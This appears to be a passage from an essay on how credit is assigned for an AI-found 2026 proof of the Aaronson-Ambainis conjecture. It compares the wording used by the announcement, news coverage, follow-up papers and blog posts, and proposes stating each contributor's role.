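PSI's announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), is inconsistent about who found the proof. It first says that the company's research system found it, and later says "we found the proof" with that system. Swayne's (2026) headline, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, describes the AI as assisting, although by Turturean's account the people assisted the AI.

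Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), four computer scientists who had worked on the problem themselves, word the credit most carefully. Their *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* names Turturean, PSI's system and Anthropic's model in one sentence, then traces each step of the proof to the research it extends. They had worked to understand the proof so that they could explain it more simply, and they don't intend to publish their explanation in a journal or at a conference. Explaining a proof earns less prestige than discovering one, but it may deserve more as machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb them.

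Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, use the traditional wording, "Turturean's certificate inequality". They had spent four months on their own approach with help from ChatGPT but could not find the result they needed, which this inequality supplied. Their short proof is dated four days after Turturean's. By Turturean's own account, he did not come up with the inequality, so the name helps readers find it but doesn't identify who thought of it. Astronomers similarly name comets after the automated surveys that spot them.

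How much admiration Turturean deserves depends on how much PSI's harness contributed to the proof compared with Anthropic's model. Outsiders don't know this, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he can't tell. If the model could have found the proof after a one-line request, Turturean's main contribution was asking for it, as the employee's was in the billing example. If the model would have failed without the harness, he built something that could do what experts had failed to do for years, which is a considerable achievement by Danaher and Nyholm's measure. Someone could find out by giving the same model the same problem without the harness.

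The proof is also a hard test for Sarkar's claim that AI replays human judgments, because no human had a proof to replay. The paper also contains a counterexample to a conjecture by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, whose plan for attacking the problem was one of its inspirations. A system that only repeated what experts had written would have repeated their conjecture. Yet Sarkar is right that many contributors go unnamed. The paper cites dozens of mathematicians whose results it uses or discusses, but it names nobody who built Anthropic's model or whose writing or labelling helped to train it. The distinction between contributing to an ability and contributing to a product explains some of these omissions, because mathematicians don't normally thank their schoolteachers in their papers. It explains the omission of the model's builders less well, since they made the thing that did the work.

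Mathematicians haven't settled on a convention for assigning credit. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), a post from later the same month, Aaronson refers to the "Alpöge/Anthropic" proof of the Riemann hypothesis, naming a person and a company. In the same sentence, he attributes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, to OpenAI and Anthropic without naming a person.

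None of these choices depends on whether Turturean and the model acted together. Aaronson and Ambainis deserve credit for posing the problem, and Reimer for a lemma he published in 2000, though none of them took part in the run. A paper can credit each contributor by stating who posed the problem, who built the system, what the system found and who checked it. Turturean's disclosure already gives most of this information and includes a table showing the order in which the models proposed and proved the main results.
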